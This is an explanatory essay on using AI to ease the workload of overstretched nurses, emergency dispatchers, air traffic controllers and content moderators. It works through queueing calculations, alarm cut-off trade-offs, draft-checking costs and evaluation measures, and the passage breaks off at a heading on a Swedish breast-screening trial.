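# Deploying AI to relieve overstretched human reviewers in safety-critical work

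## The work, the shortage and the ways AI is meant to help

Nurses, emergency dispatchers, air traffic controllers and content moderators are all reviewers in the sense that they watch, sort or judge a stream of cases, and overlooking a serious one can badly hurt somebody. They often have more cases than they have time to review, so hospitals, call centres, aviation authorities and online platforms have brought in artificial intelligence (AI), alongside older kinds of automation, to help them keep up. Whether this helps depends on how good the software is, why the reviewers ran short of time, and what their employer does with any hours the software saves. People who check the work of AI systems now face a similar shortage of time.

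### Four shifts

One controller in the tower at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport was doing two jobs when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided on the evening of 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. He was directing the airplanes landing and taking off as well as the helicopters crossing the airport's airspace. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, described his shift to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). In the 20 minutes before the collision, he had between 7 and 12 aircraft to track. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" at one point and had thought about asking for a colleague to take the helicopters, but he carried on after one of them left the airspace. Traffic then picked up again. In the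 final two minutes he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions, and he was talking to the crew of another airplane when the collision happened.

A dispatcher answers emergency calls, works out what has happened and sends police, firefighters or an ambulance. A dispatcher in Ingham County, Michigan, could take more than 100 calls in a shift, twice the usual number, according to a Bridge Michigan story that WCMU (2025) also ran. A dispatcher who misjudges a call may send help late or send the wrong kind. One dispatcher wrote in testimony to the Minnesota Legislative Commission on Pensions and Retirement that a mistake "can mean life or death" and that dispatchers handle several calls at a time while police officers handle one.

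Moderators decide whether a post or video may stay online. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) reported that Álvaro, who moderated TikTok videos in Bogotá, worked from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks. His daily target was 900 videos, at about 15 seconds each, and he once received a disciplinary notice for getting through only 700. Moderators in India told a researcher at the University of Queensland (2025) that they routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 19 seconds per item without breaks. When a moderator misses something harmful, other people see it. Gizmodo reported in *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day* that YouTube's contractors screened material including murder and child rape, and that their employer expected an error rate of 2% to 5%. At 300 items a day, each moderator would make 6 to 15 wrong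 decisions.

On a hospital ward, the serious case is the patient who is quietly getting worse. A nurse on an older people's ward in Wales told the Royal College of Nursing (RCN), a UK nurses' union, that more and more patients were arriving with failing cognition and challenging behaviour, and that the ward's nurse-to-patient ratio had to change. RCN's *Nursing leader warns collapsing nurse growth and rising complexity a ‘deadly mix’* (2026) reports that a quarter of nursing staff said registered nurse numbers were so far below what was needed that there was a "high risk" of harm on shift. In a policy brief on safe staffing, Atkin (2025) wrote that when nurses have too many patients, they miss critical signs, complications escalate and more patients die avoidably.

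### Why reviewers run short of time

An employer can be short of reviewers' time because it has too few reviewers, because they spend too few hours reviewing, because too few of them have the skill, or because too many cases come in. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

Ingham County's dispatch centre has both unfilled posts and staff who have not finished training. It has filled 42 of its 56 full-time posts, leaving 14 vacant, and only 28 of the 42 staff can do every part of the job. The other 14 are not yet fully trained. Hiring alone would fill the vacancies with more trainees for a while. Dispatch centres across the country have similar problems. Bridge Michigan cited a national survey in which 74% of centres reported vacancies and 22% of trainees failed.

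A headcount does not show how many hours staff spend on the task itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs most US civilian air traffic controllers. Its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports that they spent an average of 4.01 hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008. Over the same period, overtime rose from 2.4% to 7.3%. The agency attributes much of this to managers drawing up schedules by hand, and estimates that better scheduling software could raise the average above five hours, enough to meet its staffing target with the controllers it has.

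People can become less alert when they watch for hours without a break. Under the controllers' labour agreement, they should not work more than two hours without one. The agreement does not cover supervisors, and the supervisor in the Washington tower had been working for over four hours when the aircraft collided. The NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert as a result. Long hours also worsen the shortage. Staff at a dispatch centre in Stearns County told the Minnesota Legislative Commission on Pensions and Retirement that managers refused leave because no one could cover for them, which led to more sick calls and then more mandatory overtime.

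The workload is also a problem. Survey respondents told GCN (2024), a news site for state and local government, that administrative calls made up 60% to 75% of the volume at emergency call centres and that pocket dials were increasing. In nursing, each patient may need more care even when the number of patients hardly changes. A support worker on a Welsh mental health ward told the RCN that patients had been much sicker for about a year and that staffing had "barely seen an increase".

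The overload before the Washington collision came from how the supervisor divided the work. The tower was below its staffing target that winter, but Homendy was explicit that enough controllers were on duty that night and that the supervisor could have given the helicopters to someone else. A machine bought to make up for missing staff would not have changed how he assigned them.

### Five ways AI can help

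The simplest way to lighten a reviewer's load is to filter out some cases before they arrive. In remote patient monitoring, sensors collect data on a patient's movements and vital signs, and an off-site nurse or technician sees the data only if an algorithm rates something in it as concerning. Safety then depends on the system's sensitivity, which is the share of serious cases it recognises. If 100 patients deteriorate and the software flags 90, its sensitivity is 90%, and the off-site nurse is not alerted to the other ten. Missed cases are a main objection in National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care*. The union, which represents US nurses, argues that AI often misses patients whom a thorough hands-on assessment would have caught.

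Air traffic control uses a tool similar to the filter, but at an earlier stage. According to FAA publicity, the agency's SMART software combines 200 data streams to recommend changes in how it schedules flights and manages airspace. The software predicts where traffic will bunch up, so that the agency and the airlines can change routes and times before aircraft depart. Controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart in flight. When it announced the contract in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA promised less congestion and a lighter workload for controllers. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reported that by 12 November 2026 the system covered all 22 of the centres that handle aircraft between airports. Members of Congress had earlier raised concerns about testing and oversight.

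Software can also sort the queue without removing any cases from it. A March 2025 fact sheet from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists voice assistants that help emergency call centres decide which calls to take first. Sorting doesn't reduce the amount of work, but it changes who waits, which matters mainly when waits are long. Some older safety systems don't rank their alerts. Wilson (2026) told the NTSB in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the alert warning Washington's controllers of converging aircraft looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict.

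That alert is an example of a second opinion, in which a machine checks the same cases as the reviewer and raises an alarm when it detects trouble. The emergency call centre in Hamilton County, Tennessee, has a newer one, which picks out keywords in live calls and alerts a supervisor to critical incidents. A second opinion can miss serious cases, and it can raise false alarms by treating harmless cases as serious. People who hear too many alarms stop reacting to them. Conflict alerts were common at the Washington tower, and Wilson listed desensitisation among the investigators' concerns. Most systems treat a case as serious when its score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the serious cases but also produces more false alarms.

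The other danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its lack of an alert, without enough checking. A nurse quoted by National Nurses United said of her hospital's sepsis alarm, "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off." She acted on her own judgment, but a colleague who was reassured by the lack of an alert might have kept the same patients on the ward.

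Claims Journal (2026) reported that two controllers were on duty in the tower at New York's LaGuardia airport on 22 March 2026, and that one took over both radio frequencies while the other dealt with an emergency. The controller handling the radios cleared a fire truck to cross a runway on which a jet was about to land. The collision killed both pilots and sent 39 people to hospital, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The tower's crash-prevention system gave no alert, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. These facts do not establish that the controller was relying on the system, but they show that such a system can fail to alert a busy person when an alert is most needed.

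A fourth use is paperwork. Nashville's emergency call centre has used software to transcribe calls since June 2024, and other centres use AI to translate callers' speech live. Reducing paperwork can also improve safety. When the conflict alert sounded in Washington, the assistant controller, whose main duty was to watch for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB concluded that the notes should have waited. Software that drafts such notes would remove the temptation to write them during an alert, though somebody still has to read the draft.

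Finally, AI can handle a case alone. Charleston County, South Carolina, has an AI call taker named Matthew for its administrative lines and an online portal. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant processes up to 40% of calls on the administrative lines, according to CISA. This approach saves the most dispatcher time per case, because dispatchers spend none on calls the software completes. It also carries a greater version of the filter's risk, because people in trouble do not always ring the right number and the software must recognise an emergency that arrives on the wrong line.

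### What counts as help

Relief means that reviewers' load falls and that outcomes for the people they protect stay as good or get better. A platform that halves its moderators' queue by letting more violent videos through has not provided relief in this sense, because the moderators have less work but users are less protected.

Automation may also shift some of the work it appears to save from one group of reviewers to another. A speaker in a National Nurses United press release said that nurses answer false alarms, check the AI's recommendations for errors, and feed data into applications that learn from them. A hospital that counts only the minutes its software saves will miss this work.

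The longer-term worry is hollowing out, in which an organisation loses staff, skill, attention or spare capacity after automation arrives, and its people become less able to do the work themselves. Much depends on how the organisation uses the hours it saves. A dispatch centre could use them for breaks and to finish training its trainees, or it could leave its vacancies open and then have too few people on the day the software fails. How far automation reduces attention and skill in practice, and how well these tools have performed in each of the four fields, are empirical questions.

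### Compared with what?

Arguments about AI in these jobs often go unresolved because one side compares an overloaded team that has AI with the same team without AI, while the other compares it with a fully staffed team.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overloaded team misses ten of 100 serious cases on its own and seven with AI, while a fully staffed team without AI would miss four. A manager could truthfully report that the software prevented three missed cases, and a union could correctly reply that proper staffing would have protected three people who came to harm. Better measurements of the software would not end the argument, because both sides could accept every figure.

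Managers tend to plan around the staff they already have. "We can't continue to operate the same way and expect better results," Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said when the agency published its workforce plan. He told the Washington Examiner (*FAA leaves air traffic controller raises in limbo*, 2026) that he wanted to get "as much utilization out of our workforce as we can". Unions tend to focus on how many staff they think there should be. A nurse in the National Nurses United release said that employers use AI to justify "the crisis conditions they've made us work under". There are exceptions: Michigan Public (2025) reported that a controller in the Midwest was dismayed to see union leaders join federal officials in rallying around new equipment, because many controllers were troubled instead by their schedules, overtime and pay.

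Which comparison matters more depends on whether full staffing is achievable, and how soon. New controllers need two to three years of training after they reach a facility. The FAA hired 2,028 trainees in the 2025 financial year but, after losses, gained only 568 people. For a tower that is short-staffed tonight, the manager's comparison is the practical one. Nursing may be different. National Nurses United counts 1.3 million licensed US nurses who choose not to work and says better conditions would bring them back. If that is even partly true, hospitals could choose to staff fully fairly soon, and the union's comparison deserves more weight. It also deserves more weight if buying the software makes an employer less inclined to hire. A fully staffed team could also use AI, and the FAA's plan aims for something like this, with 2,200 new hires in 2026 alongside new automation.

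The standard for "fully staffed" is negotiable. Oregon law defines it for hospitals as at most five patients per nurse on adult medical and surgical units, falling to four on 1 June 2026, according to *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy* from AFT, a US union whose members include nurses. National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) explains that the FAA assumes in its models that an air traffic control facility can cover every position it should open on a 90th-percentile day, one busier than nine days in ten. The FAA has also changed its estimate of how much time controllers are available for duty, and now calculates that it needs fewer controllers to cover the same positions. Its target of 12,563 is roughly 1,600 above the number of certified controllers in April 2026, about 11,000, but the Washington Examiner put the shortage at about 3,000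 that August. Moderators have even less basis for claiming a shortage, because the numbers that govern their shifts, 900 videos or 1,500 items, are output targets, which don't show how many people it would take to do the work well.

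## Calculating how much relief a system would give

Before buying a system, anyone who knows how many cases come in, how long each one takes and how many people are on duty can estimate how it would change waiting times. Waits do not shrink in proportion to the work removed. If software takes a fifth of the calls at a busy emergency call centre, the average wait may fall by more than 80% or it may rise, depending on which calls the software takes and what the centre does with its staff.

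### Why waits climb so steeply

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up:

utilisation = cases arriving per minute × average minutes per case ÷ number of people on duty

Suppose ten call takers receive three calls a minute, and each call takes three minutes on average. That is enough work to occupy nine people, so the ten are busy 90% of the time. About two-thirds of callers still have to wait, and the average wait across all callers is about 120 seconds. This happens because calls arrive at uneven intervals. Five may come within 20 seconds, just after a lull in which several call takers had nothing to do, and the call takers cannot recover that idle time.

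Call centres usually estimate the wait with a formula called Erlang C, which Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison, in *Evaluating the Erlang C and Erlang A Models for Call Center Modeling*, set out along with its weaknesses. Let N be the number of people on duty, h the average handling time, and a the load, meaning the number of people the work would keep fully occupied (nine in the example). Then:

mean wait = P × h ÷ (N − a)

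P is the probability that a caller finds everyone busy. It equals A ÷ (A + B), where A is (a^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − a), and B is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for whole numbers k from 0 to N − 1. In the example, P is 0.67 and N − a is 1, so the mean wait is 0.67 × 3 ÷ 1, or two minutes.

The wait rises steeply because the formula divides by N − a, the spare capacity. With ten call takers, spare capacity halves when the load rises from eight people's work to nine, so callers who queue wait twice as long, and more callers have to queue. For three-minute calls, the average wait is 37 seconds at 80% utilisation, 120 seconds at 90%, about five minutes at 95% and 29 minutes at 99%. At 100% there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts.

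Waiting times also depend on the size of the team. A lone dispatcher who is 90% busy with three-minute calls keeps callers waiting 27 minutes on average, because there is no colleague to pick up the next call. A small rural centre therefore needs more spare time per dispatcher than a big city one to give the same service.

### What diverting calls would do

If an AI system completes a fifth of the calls without help, the load falls from nine people's work to 7.2, and the average wait drops from 120 seconds to 16.

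That assumes the software takes a representative fifth of calls. It is more likely to handle the simplest calls, which are often short. If the calls it takes last only 1.5 minutes each, the centre loses a fifth of its calls but only a tenth of its work, and the average wait is 46 seconds. A supplier who accurately reports the percentage of calls handled can therefore make the saving in work look twice as large as it is.

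The result also depends on staffing. If the centre loses a fifth of its calls and cuts a fifth of its posts, the remaining eight people are 90% busy, as the original ten were. The average wait is 158 seconds, longer than it was at the start, because smaller teams have longer waits at the same utilisation.

| What the centre does | Call takers | Utilisation | Average wait | Answered within 15 seconds |
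|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 90% | 120 s | 38% |
| AI takes a fifth of calls | 10 | 72% | 16 s | 80% |
| AI takes the short fifth | 10 | 81% | 46 s | 62% |
| AI takes a fifth, one post cut | 9 | 80% | 43 s | 63% |
| AI takes a fifth, two posts cut | 8 | 90% | 158 s | 34% |
| AI takes the short fifth, one post cut | 9 | 90% | 154 s | 36% |

If the software takes the short calls and the centre cuts two posts, the remaining eight people have 8.1 people's work, so they never catch up.

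The last column matters because US emergency call centres must answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, according to the standard quoted in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. None of the options in the table meets that standard. By the same formula, the centre would need 14 call takers to meet it without AI and 12 with a representative fifth of calls diverted. The software therefore reduces the number of call takers needed by two, but the centre has only ten. A manager who cut two of them because of the software would leave the centre four short of the 12 it needs.

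Los Angeles police used an Erlang calculator to work out how many 911 operators they needed. *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (Los Angeles Police Commission, 2026) puts the requirement at 100 operators over 24 hours, given an average of 332 emergency calls an hour. Actual staffing was far lower. On 4 August 2024, the centre assigned 24 operators to 911 calls and answered 45% of them within 15 seconds. On the same date in 2025, it had 34 operators and slightly fewer calls, and it answered 65% in time. On 14 August 2025, it had one more operator than a year earlier but 6% more calls, and the share answered in time fell from 47% to 44%. A few pairs of days prove little, but they illustrate how growth in calls can immediately offset the contribution of a new hire.

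### How far to trust the formula

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently at a known average rate, that staff answer them in order, and that everyone works at the same speed. It also assumes that call lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones, and that nobody hangs up while waiting.

Robbins and colleagues worry most about the last assumption. Callers who give up shorten the queue for everyone else, so the formula tends to predict longer waits than callers experience. In an emergency service that is little comfort, because the callers who hang up get no help. Los Angeles received 2.95 million 911 calls in 2024 and answered 2.40 million, and some of the unanswered 19% were probably from people who hung up while waiting.

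Other errors make the forecast too optimistic. Robbins had earlier compared predicted with actual call volumes in 11 call-centre projects and found an average error above 10% in eight, and above 25% in four. In the example, 10% more calls than expected would raise utilisation from 90% to 99%. The formula then gives an average wait of 29 minutes. Waits would take much longer than a shift to reach that average, but the queue would grow throughout the shift.

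Breaks are easier to overlook. Koole, Li and Ding (2024), in *Call center data analysis and model validation*, compared several models with the records of a Rotterdam call centre that received 1.5 million calls in a year. Staff spent an average of only 6.7% of their paid time on breaks, yet leaving breaks out of the model raised its typical error in predicting the share of calls answered on time from 3 percentage points to 8.5. The exponential assumption plainly doesn't fit real calls, but it added almost no error as long as the average length was right. In the ten-person example, breaks at the Rotterdam rate would leave call takers busy for about 96% of their time at their desks.

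Since the errors run in both directions, the formula is better for comparing options than for predicting a particular wait. Its comparisons can match real results well. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) checked a queueing model against records from a US academic hospital. The hospital had installed software that looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and moved suspected cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. For patients who had a clot, the average time from scan to first report fell from 69 minutes to 47 during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could easily be chance. The model predicted savings of about 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times.

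The same software made a large difference in working hours and almost none at other times because the radiologists' workload differed. The team's figures for arrivals and reading times imply that three radiologists would have been about 95% busy in working hours and 64% outside them. The model predicts that adding a fourth radiologist in working hours would almost eliminate the time saving. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) had already shown mathematically that triage software helps most where a department is busy and short of staff.

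The match calls for caution. Nobody recorded how many radiologists were available at each moment, and staff said there were usually three or four, so the agreement depends on having picked three. The study also compared an earlier period with one that began around the end of 2019 and included the pandemic. Because the software only reordered the queue, other patients had to wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the model to departments that run several such tools at once, and estimates both the time saved for some patients and the delays for others.

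### Choosing the cut-off

The calculations so far are for software that makes no mistakes. Software that answers a non-emergency line has to pick out the emergency calls that reach it by accident, and its owner has to choose a cut-off for treating a call as an emergency.

Suppose that 1,000 people call such a line each day and 20 of the calls are real emergencies. At one cut-off, the software flags 95% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 calls. It passes 117 calls to people, made up of 19 emergencies and 98 harmless calls, and misses one emergency a day. At a lower cut-off, it flags 99% of the emergencies but wrongly flags 30% of the other calls. People then take about 314 calls a day, and the software misses one emergency every five days.

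The lower cut-off adds about 246 calls for each additional emergency caught, or some 12 hours of call takers' time at three minutes a call. Few people would refuse to use that much staff time to save someone in cardiac arrest. But if the same people also answer the emergency line, the extra calls delay everyone else. If the ten call takers who were already 90% busy took the extra 197 calls, spread evenly over 24 hours, the average wait would rise from two minutes to about four. If they were only 72% busy, it would rise from 16 seconds to 25. The centres that most need the software may therefore be unable to use a cautious cut-off that would be workable in a centre with spare capacity.

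*Customer Service Operations* (2026) is a mathematical study of when a chatbot or a junior agent should pass a customer on to an expert. In its model, the best rule depends on how many customers are arriving and whether an expert is free. An online shop can reasonably let its chatbot keep more customers when the experts are busy. An emergency service that did the same would miss more emergencies on its busiest nights, so it has more reason to fix the cut-off in advance and have enough experts on duty to take the calls passed on to them.

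Setting the cut-off very low can also reduce the benefit. When Thompson and colleagues lowered the cut-off in their model of the radiology department, the time saved for patients with clots rose, levelled off and then fell, as more scans without clots joined theirs at the front of the queue. Software that flags every scan saves no time because it leaves the order of the queue unchanged.

False alarms also make emergencies a smaller share of what reviewers see. In the telephone example, 16% of the calls that reach people are emergencies at the stricter cut-off, compared with only 6% at the lower one. A call taker who has heard 15 harmless calls in a row may listen less closely to the next. The calculation leaves out this effect, as well as the emergencies that people would miss if they took all 1,000 calls themselves. Without an estimate of that number, nobody can tell whether missing one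 emergency a day is worse than having no software. YouTube faced a similar choice in 2020, when it had far fewer human reviewers than usual.

### When a draft saves time

Software that drafts a report or a reply leaves the case on the reviewer's desk. It saves time only if

checking time + (chance that the draft needs repair × average repair time) < time to do the job by hand

with any time spent writing instructions or waiting for the draft added to the left-hand side.

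Suppose a nurse takes 30 minutes to write an incident report. If checking an AI draft takes 8 minutes, and one draft in ten has a fault that takes an hour to fix, the nurse spends 14 minutes per report on average and the tool saves 16. If checking takes 15 minutes and three drafts in ten need the hour's repair, the average is 33 minutes, which is longer than writing the report without the tool. A demonstration of the tool drafting a report would look equally good in both cases, because the draft appears in seconds either way.

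*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, used a version of this condition. The calculation adds the model's time, an expert's time to review the result and, if the result isn't good enough, the expert's time to do the whole task by hand. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines the published figures. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a result. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the expert's own work 39% of the time, so with its help the expert worked only 1.12 times as fast. On these figures, a model has to produce acceptable work on more than 28% of tasks to save time.

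Newer models are much better than GPT-5, but better drafts cannot raise this speed-up much. Even with a perfect model that answered instantly, an expert who still spent 109 minutes on each review would work only 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI had announced that models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure covers only the model's own working time. The time reviewers spend checking limits how much faster they can work, so it is worth measuring first.

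Hospitals have measured how much relief clinicians get from AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital where staff and patients did not write in English, clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. Those who kept a good part of it wrote their replies faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time was about the same. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in primary care. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies.

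Many clinicians nevertheless like the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such tools, in which measured time savings were inconsistent although many clinicians felt less burdened. That feeling may be worth having for its own sake, since starting from a blank page is tiring, but it is a poor guide to hours saved. In an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, software developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points, so an employer that plans its rota around a staff survey could be badly wrong.

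Even a tool that passes the test won't relieve an overloaded team unless enough of the work goes through it, as *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows. Say a team can do 100 hours of work a day and receives 220 reports that take 30 minutes each by hand, which is 110 hours of work. A tool that saves 16 minutes a report must handle at least 38 of them, about 17%, just to stop the backlog growing. If too many staff ignore the tool, the backlog will grow every day even though the tool works.

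Bartolucci and Vivo also show how average task time can fall while waits get longer. A case that takes a long time to fix delays every case behind it, so the wait depends on how much task times vary as well as on their average. Suppose a single reviewer takes exactly ten minutes over each case by hand and is busy 60% of the time. By the standard formula for one server, cases wait 7.5 minutes on average. With AI drafts, each check takes five minutes, but one case in 20 has a mistake that takes another hour to fix. A productivity report would record a 20% fall in average time per case, from ten minutes to eight, and the reviewer would be busy only 48% of the time, but cases would wait 13.6 minutes on average.

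The result reverses when the reviewer is at 95% utilisation. The same tool then cuts the average wait from 95 minutes to about 47, because reducing the reviewer's load shortens the wait more than the occasional hour-long repair lengthens it. So occasional long repairs are a bigger objection to AI drafts in a quiet office than in an overwhelmed one, provided the reviewers keep checking properly.

The quickest way to save time with an AI draft is to check it less. Lijo examines an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worthwhile only if somebody could find and undo a wrong answer with less than about 47 minutes of work.

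Some drafts are safe to pass unread. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile when the share of faulty drafts is higher than the average time it takes to find a fault, divided by the difference between the time a missed fault takes to deal with later and the time it takes to fix now. If a fault takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to fix now and 600 minutes to deal with later, the threshold is about 0.85%. To be 95% sure that a tool's share of faulty drafts is below that threshold, someone must check 352 drafts and find no faults. Where a missed fault could kill a patient, the threshold is far lower, so far more drafts must be checked.

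Hurried reviewers don't redo this calculation for each draft. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that as a queue grows, a reviewer trying to keep total losses down will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each one they do check, because every minute of checking delays everyone waiting. An employer who measures checking time on a quiet day will get a figure that doesn't apply on busy days, when the tool matters most.

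### How people work under load

The formulas treat handling time as fixed. In practice people work faster when there is more to do, at least for a while.

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured this in a US teaching hospital, looking first at 17,000 trips by porters moving patients around the building. When the porters' load rose by 20%, trips took about 3% less time, but after several hours of unusually heavy work, the porters slowed down.

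They then studied 2,740 patients in the hospital's heart and chest surgery unit. A 10% rise in the number of patients in the unit was associated with stays about 20% shorter, a difference of more than two days. But a sustained rush was associated with longer stays, by about 2% for a week at one percentage point above the usual occupancy. Staff could clear beds quickly for a few days, but then patients began to move through the unit more slowly.

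Deaths followed a similar pattern. How full the unit was during a patient's stay had no statistically significant effect on whether the patient died in hospital, but how full it had been in the week before the patient arrived did. When average occupancy over that week had been ten percentage points above the usual level, the risk of death was about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8%, which is about a third more deaths. However, the data would also fit a much smaller or much larger effect. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that something else about those weeks made patients more likely to die. Patients who left early because the unit was full were also more likely to die within 30 days, by less than one death per 1,000 patients.

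Later studies broadly agree about how workload affects speed. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that patients' stays lengthen as a hospital fills, then shorten as staff hurry, and then lengthen again when staff can't go any faster. Its calculations suggest that bringing in flexible staff at busy times would work better than relying on everyone to speed up, and could have saved the hospitals studied up to $138 million over 23 months.

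The studies agree less about harm to patients. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a study by Elliott and colleagues of hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on the wards. The study linked heavier workloads to longer stays and higher costs, but found no link with deaths, emergency team calls, readmissions or patient satisfaction. Its patients differed from those in the surgical unit, where nearly 7% died, and a tired doctor's lapse may be less often fatal on a general ward. These findings are a reason not to assume that every hour of relief saves lives.

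Overwork can also affect unmonitored work first. In *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, Powell, Savin and Savva (2012) found that overworked doctors in a trauma department recorded fewer of their patients as severe cases, which cost the hospital money. The doctors were probably skimping on documentation. If so, a tool that takes over paperwork may improve the records without freeing much time, because the staff had already stopped doing the paperwork properly.

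A handling time measured during a crisis is too short because staff are rushing, so the real shortage is worse than the formula's estimate. When software takes away some of the load, people slow down to a pace they can sustain. In the ten-person call centre, suppose the remaining calls lengthen from 3 minutes to 3.3 once the pressure eases. The average wait is then 37 seconds, not 16. An evaluator who measured only waiting times would think that more than a sixth of the benefit had been lost, although callers might have been getting more careful conversations instead.

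### Three uses for the saved hours

An employer can use saved hours to spend more time on each case, handle more cases or employ fewer staff. In the call-centre example, the software frees the equivalent of 1.8 people, and any of that time used for one purpose is unavailable for the others.

If all the saved time went to longer calls, each call could last 3.75 minutes. Utilisation would return to 90% and the average wait would reach 150 seconds, so callers would get more attention but wait longer than before. Adding 18 seconds to each call, as in the calculation above, would use less of the saved time and keep the queue short. The right amount of extra time depends on what goes wrong when call takers rush, which a supervisor can find out by listening to recordings.

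If the centre takes on more calls instead, perhaps from a neighbouring county, it can return to three calls a minute and the original two-minute wait. The same staff then answer more people, which may benefit the public, but they are as busy as before, so it would be wrong to describe the purchase as relief for them. Call volume can also rise without any decision by the centre, if people ring more often because someone now picks up.

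Cutting staff offers the clearest savings but is the hardest choice to undo. With nine call takers instead of ten, the average wait is 43 seconds, still far shorter than before the software arrived. But when the software stops working, its calls return to people. With ten call takers, waits go back to two minutes. Nine have exactly as much work as they can do, with no spare capacity for a busy spell. Eight fall behind by 20 calls an hour if nobody hangs up.

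Breaks and training also take people off the phones. If one of the ten is always away, the queue is the same as with nine posts, but the tenth person can come back when the software fails. In a centre like Ingham County's, where a third of the staff are still learning parts of the job, an hour of training a day may also help next year's callers more than cutting another few seconds from this year's wait.

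## Testing whether outcomes improve

An employer can count completed cases and hours saved soon after introducing a system, but neither figure shows whether the people the system serves are safer. An AI call taker in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. That total would be the same if the software had treated a few heart attacks as routine enquiries. Hours saved are no better as a measure of safety, because closing a case wrongly saves as much time as closing it correctly.

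An AI system can perform poorly for years before anyone finds out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independently tested it. Researchers who checked its record over 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these rates on the ward.

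### What to measure

An evaluation needs five measures. The examples in the table are for software that answers a non-emergency phone line.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Serious cases missed | Emergencies the software treated as routine, as a share of all emergencies that reached it |
| Harm to the people protected | Deaths and serious injuries, including among people who waited longer because of the software |
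| Work passed to others | Extra calls, visits and checks for ambulance crews, clinics and supervisors |
| Performance without the tool | The share of emergencies that call takers recognise when the software is off |
| Staffing a year later | Posts filled, overtime, resignations and trainees who have qualified |

Missed cases are hard to count because nobody notices them at the time. A centre that reviews only the calls its software passed to people will find false alarms but no misses, so it also has to check the calls the software kept. In the earlier example of a line with 1,000 calls a day, the software kept 883 and missed one emergency among them. A supervisor who listened to a random 5% of those calls, about 44 a day, would find a miss about once every 20 days. Matching callers to ambulance and hospital records from the few days after each call would find more misses with less listening.

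The number of misses is an imperfect measure of harm, because some misses are harmless and people can be harmed in other ways. Software that moves some patients up a queue makes others wait longer, so an evaluator who follows only the patients it flagged will see the benefit but not the effect of the delays on other patients.

Displaced work often moves to a different organisation. In England's NHS 111 phone service, call handlers without clinical training use software to decide where to send people with urgent, non-emergency problems. Planners expected the service to reduce calls to the 999 ambulance service. *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013) compared four pilot areas with three areas without the service. NHS 111 triaged 277,163 calls in its first year, and calls to an older advice line fell by 19%. But 999 calls did not fall, and ambulance incidents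 rose by 2.9%. The software was not AI, but an AI call taker that sent too many people to the ambulance service would also add to ambulance crews' work, and the call centre could not detect this from its own figures.

Staff may also lose skill while a tool is working well. This may have happened to endoscopists in Poland, who found fewer growths without AI than before after using it for a few months. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided performance, though researchers haven't yet shown that these make patients safer. The first audit has to take place before the launch to provide a baseline.

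Staffing needs to be checked again after the next budget is set, because that is usually when employers decide which posts to keep. A three-month pilot can end with every member of staff still in place and the queue much shorter. If the employer then leaves two vacancies unfilled, the queue may return to its old length, and the pilot's report will be out of date.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

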